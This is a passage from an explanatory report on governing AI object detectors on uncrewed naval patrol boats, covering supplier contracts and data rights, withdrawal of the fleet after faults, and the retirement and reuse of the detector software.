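GAO found that some agencies buy AI as a service, in which the supplier provides the model's output on an ongoing basis. If a navy bought a boat's detector this way, the supplier could change the model while the safety case still described the old one. GAO also lists concerns that suppliers may train models on flawed data and that performance may decline over time. A navy can't investigate either problem properly without access to the data and the model, and its rights to them may depend on who paid for development.

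The September 2026 instruction requires enough intellectual property and data rights for the department to operate, maintain and modify its software over the long term. It also makes suppliers report critical security vulnerabilities, but a detector that misses wooden boats has a safety fault, which may not count as a vulnerability. The contract for the example boat should therefore give the navy:

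- a copy of every model version that goes to sea
- ownership of the boats' recordings
- the right to run its own tests and to refuse an update
- prompt notice of dangerous failures that other customers have found

Training data is harder to negotiate because it may be the supplier's most valuable asset, and demanding all of it could raise the price or drive good companies away. As a compromise, the supplier could leave a copy with a third party, which would release it to the navy if the supplier goes out of business or ends its support. Without a copy, the navy could be unable to retrain the detector when the enemy changes its boats.

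### Taking the boats out of service

A temporary withdrawal is easier to order if the commander has a replacement ready. If the ten boats are the harbour's only patrol, there will be strong pressure to explain away a month of poor performance. The navy should keep a crewed boat available and let the duty holder or risk acceptance authority withdraw the fleet without the commander's consent. Boats should return only after engineers have found the cause and repeated the affected tests, because a quiet week in harbour doesn't show that the fault is fixed.

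Some problems justify permanent withdrawal. Suppose the enemy finds a new way past the detector every 20 days and each update takes 10 days. The fleet would be vulnerable half the time, however good the updates were. The navy would have to speed up its updates, use the boats for a less exposed task or retire them. The same applies if restrictions leave too little useful patrol time, or if nobody can maintain the software any longer.

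When a boat is retired, the crew removes its ammunition, erases its keys and disconnects it from the command network. The records should be kept, because an investigation or another programme may need them. The September instruction requires the department's organisations to keep managing records after software is retired, and encourages them to reuse software across the department. A retired boat's detector could therefore be reused on a vessel with a higher camera, a different top speed and no separate radar. Records of the detector's known failures and the limits of its tests should go with it, and the new vessel needs its own safety case.
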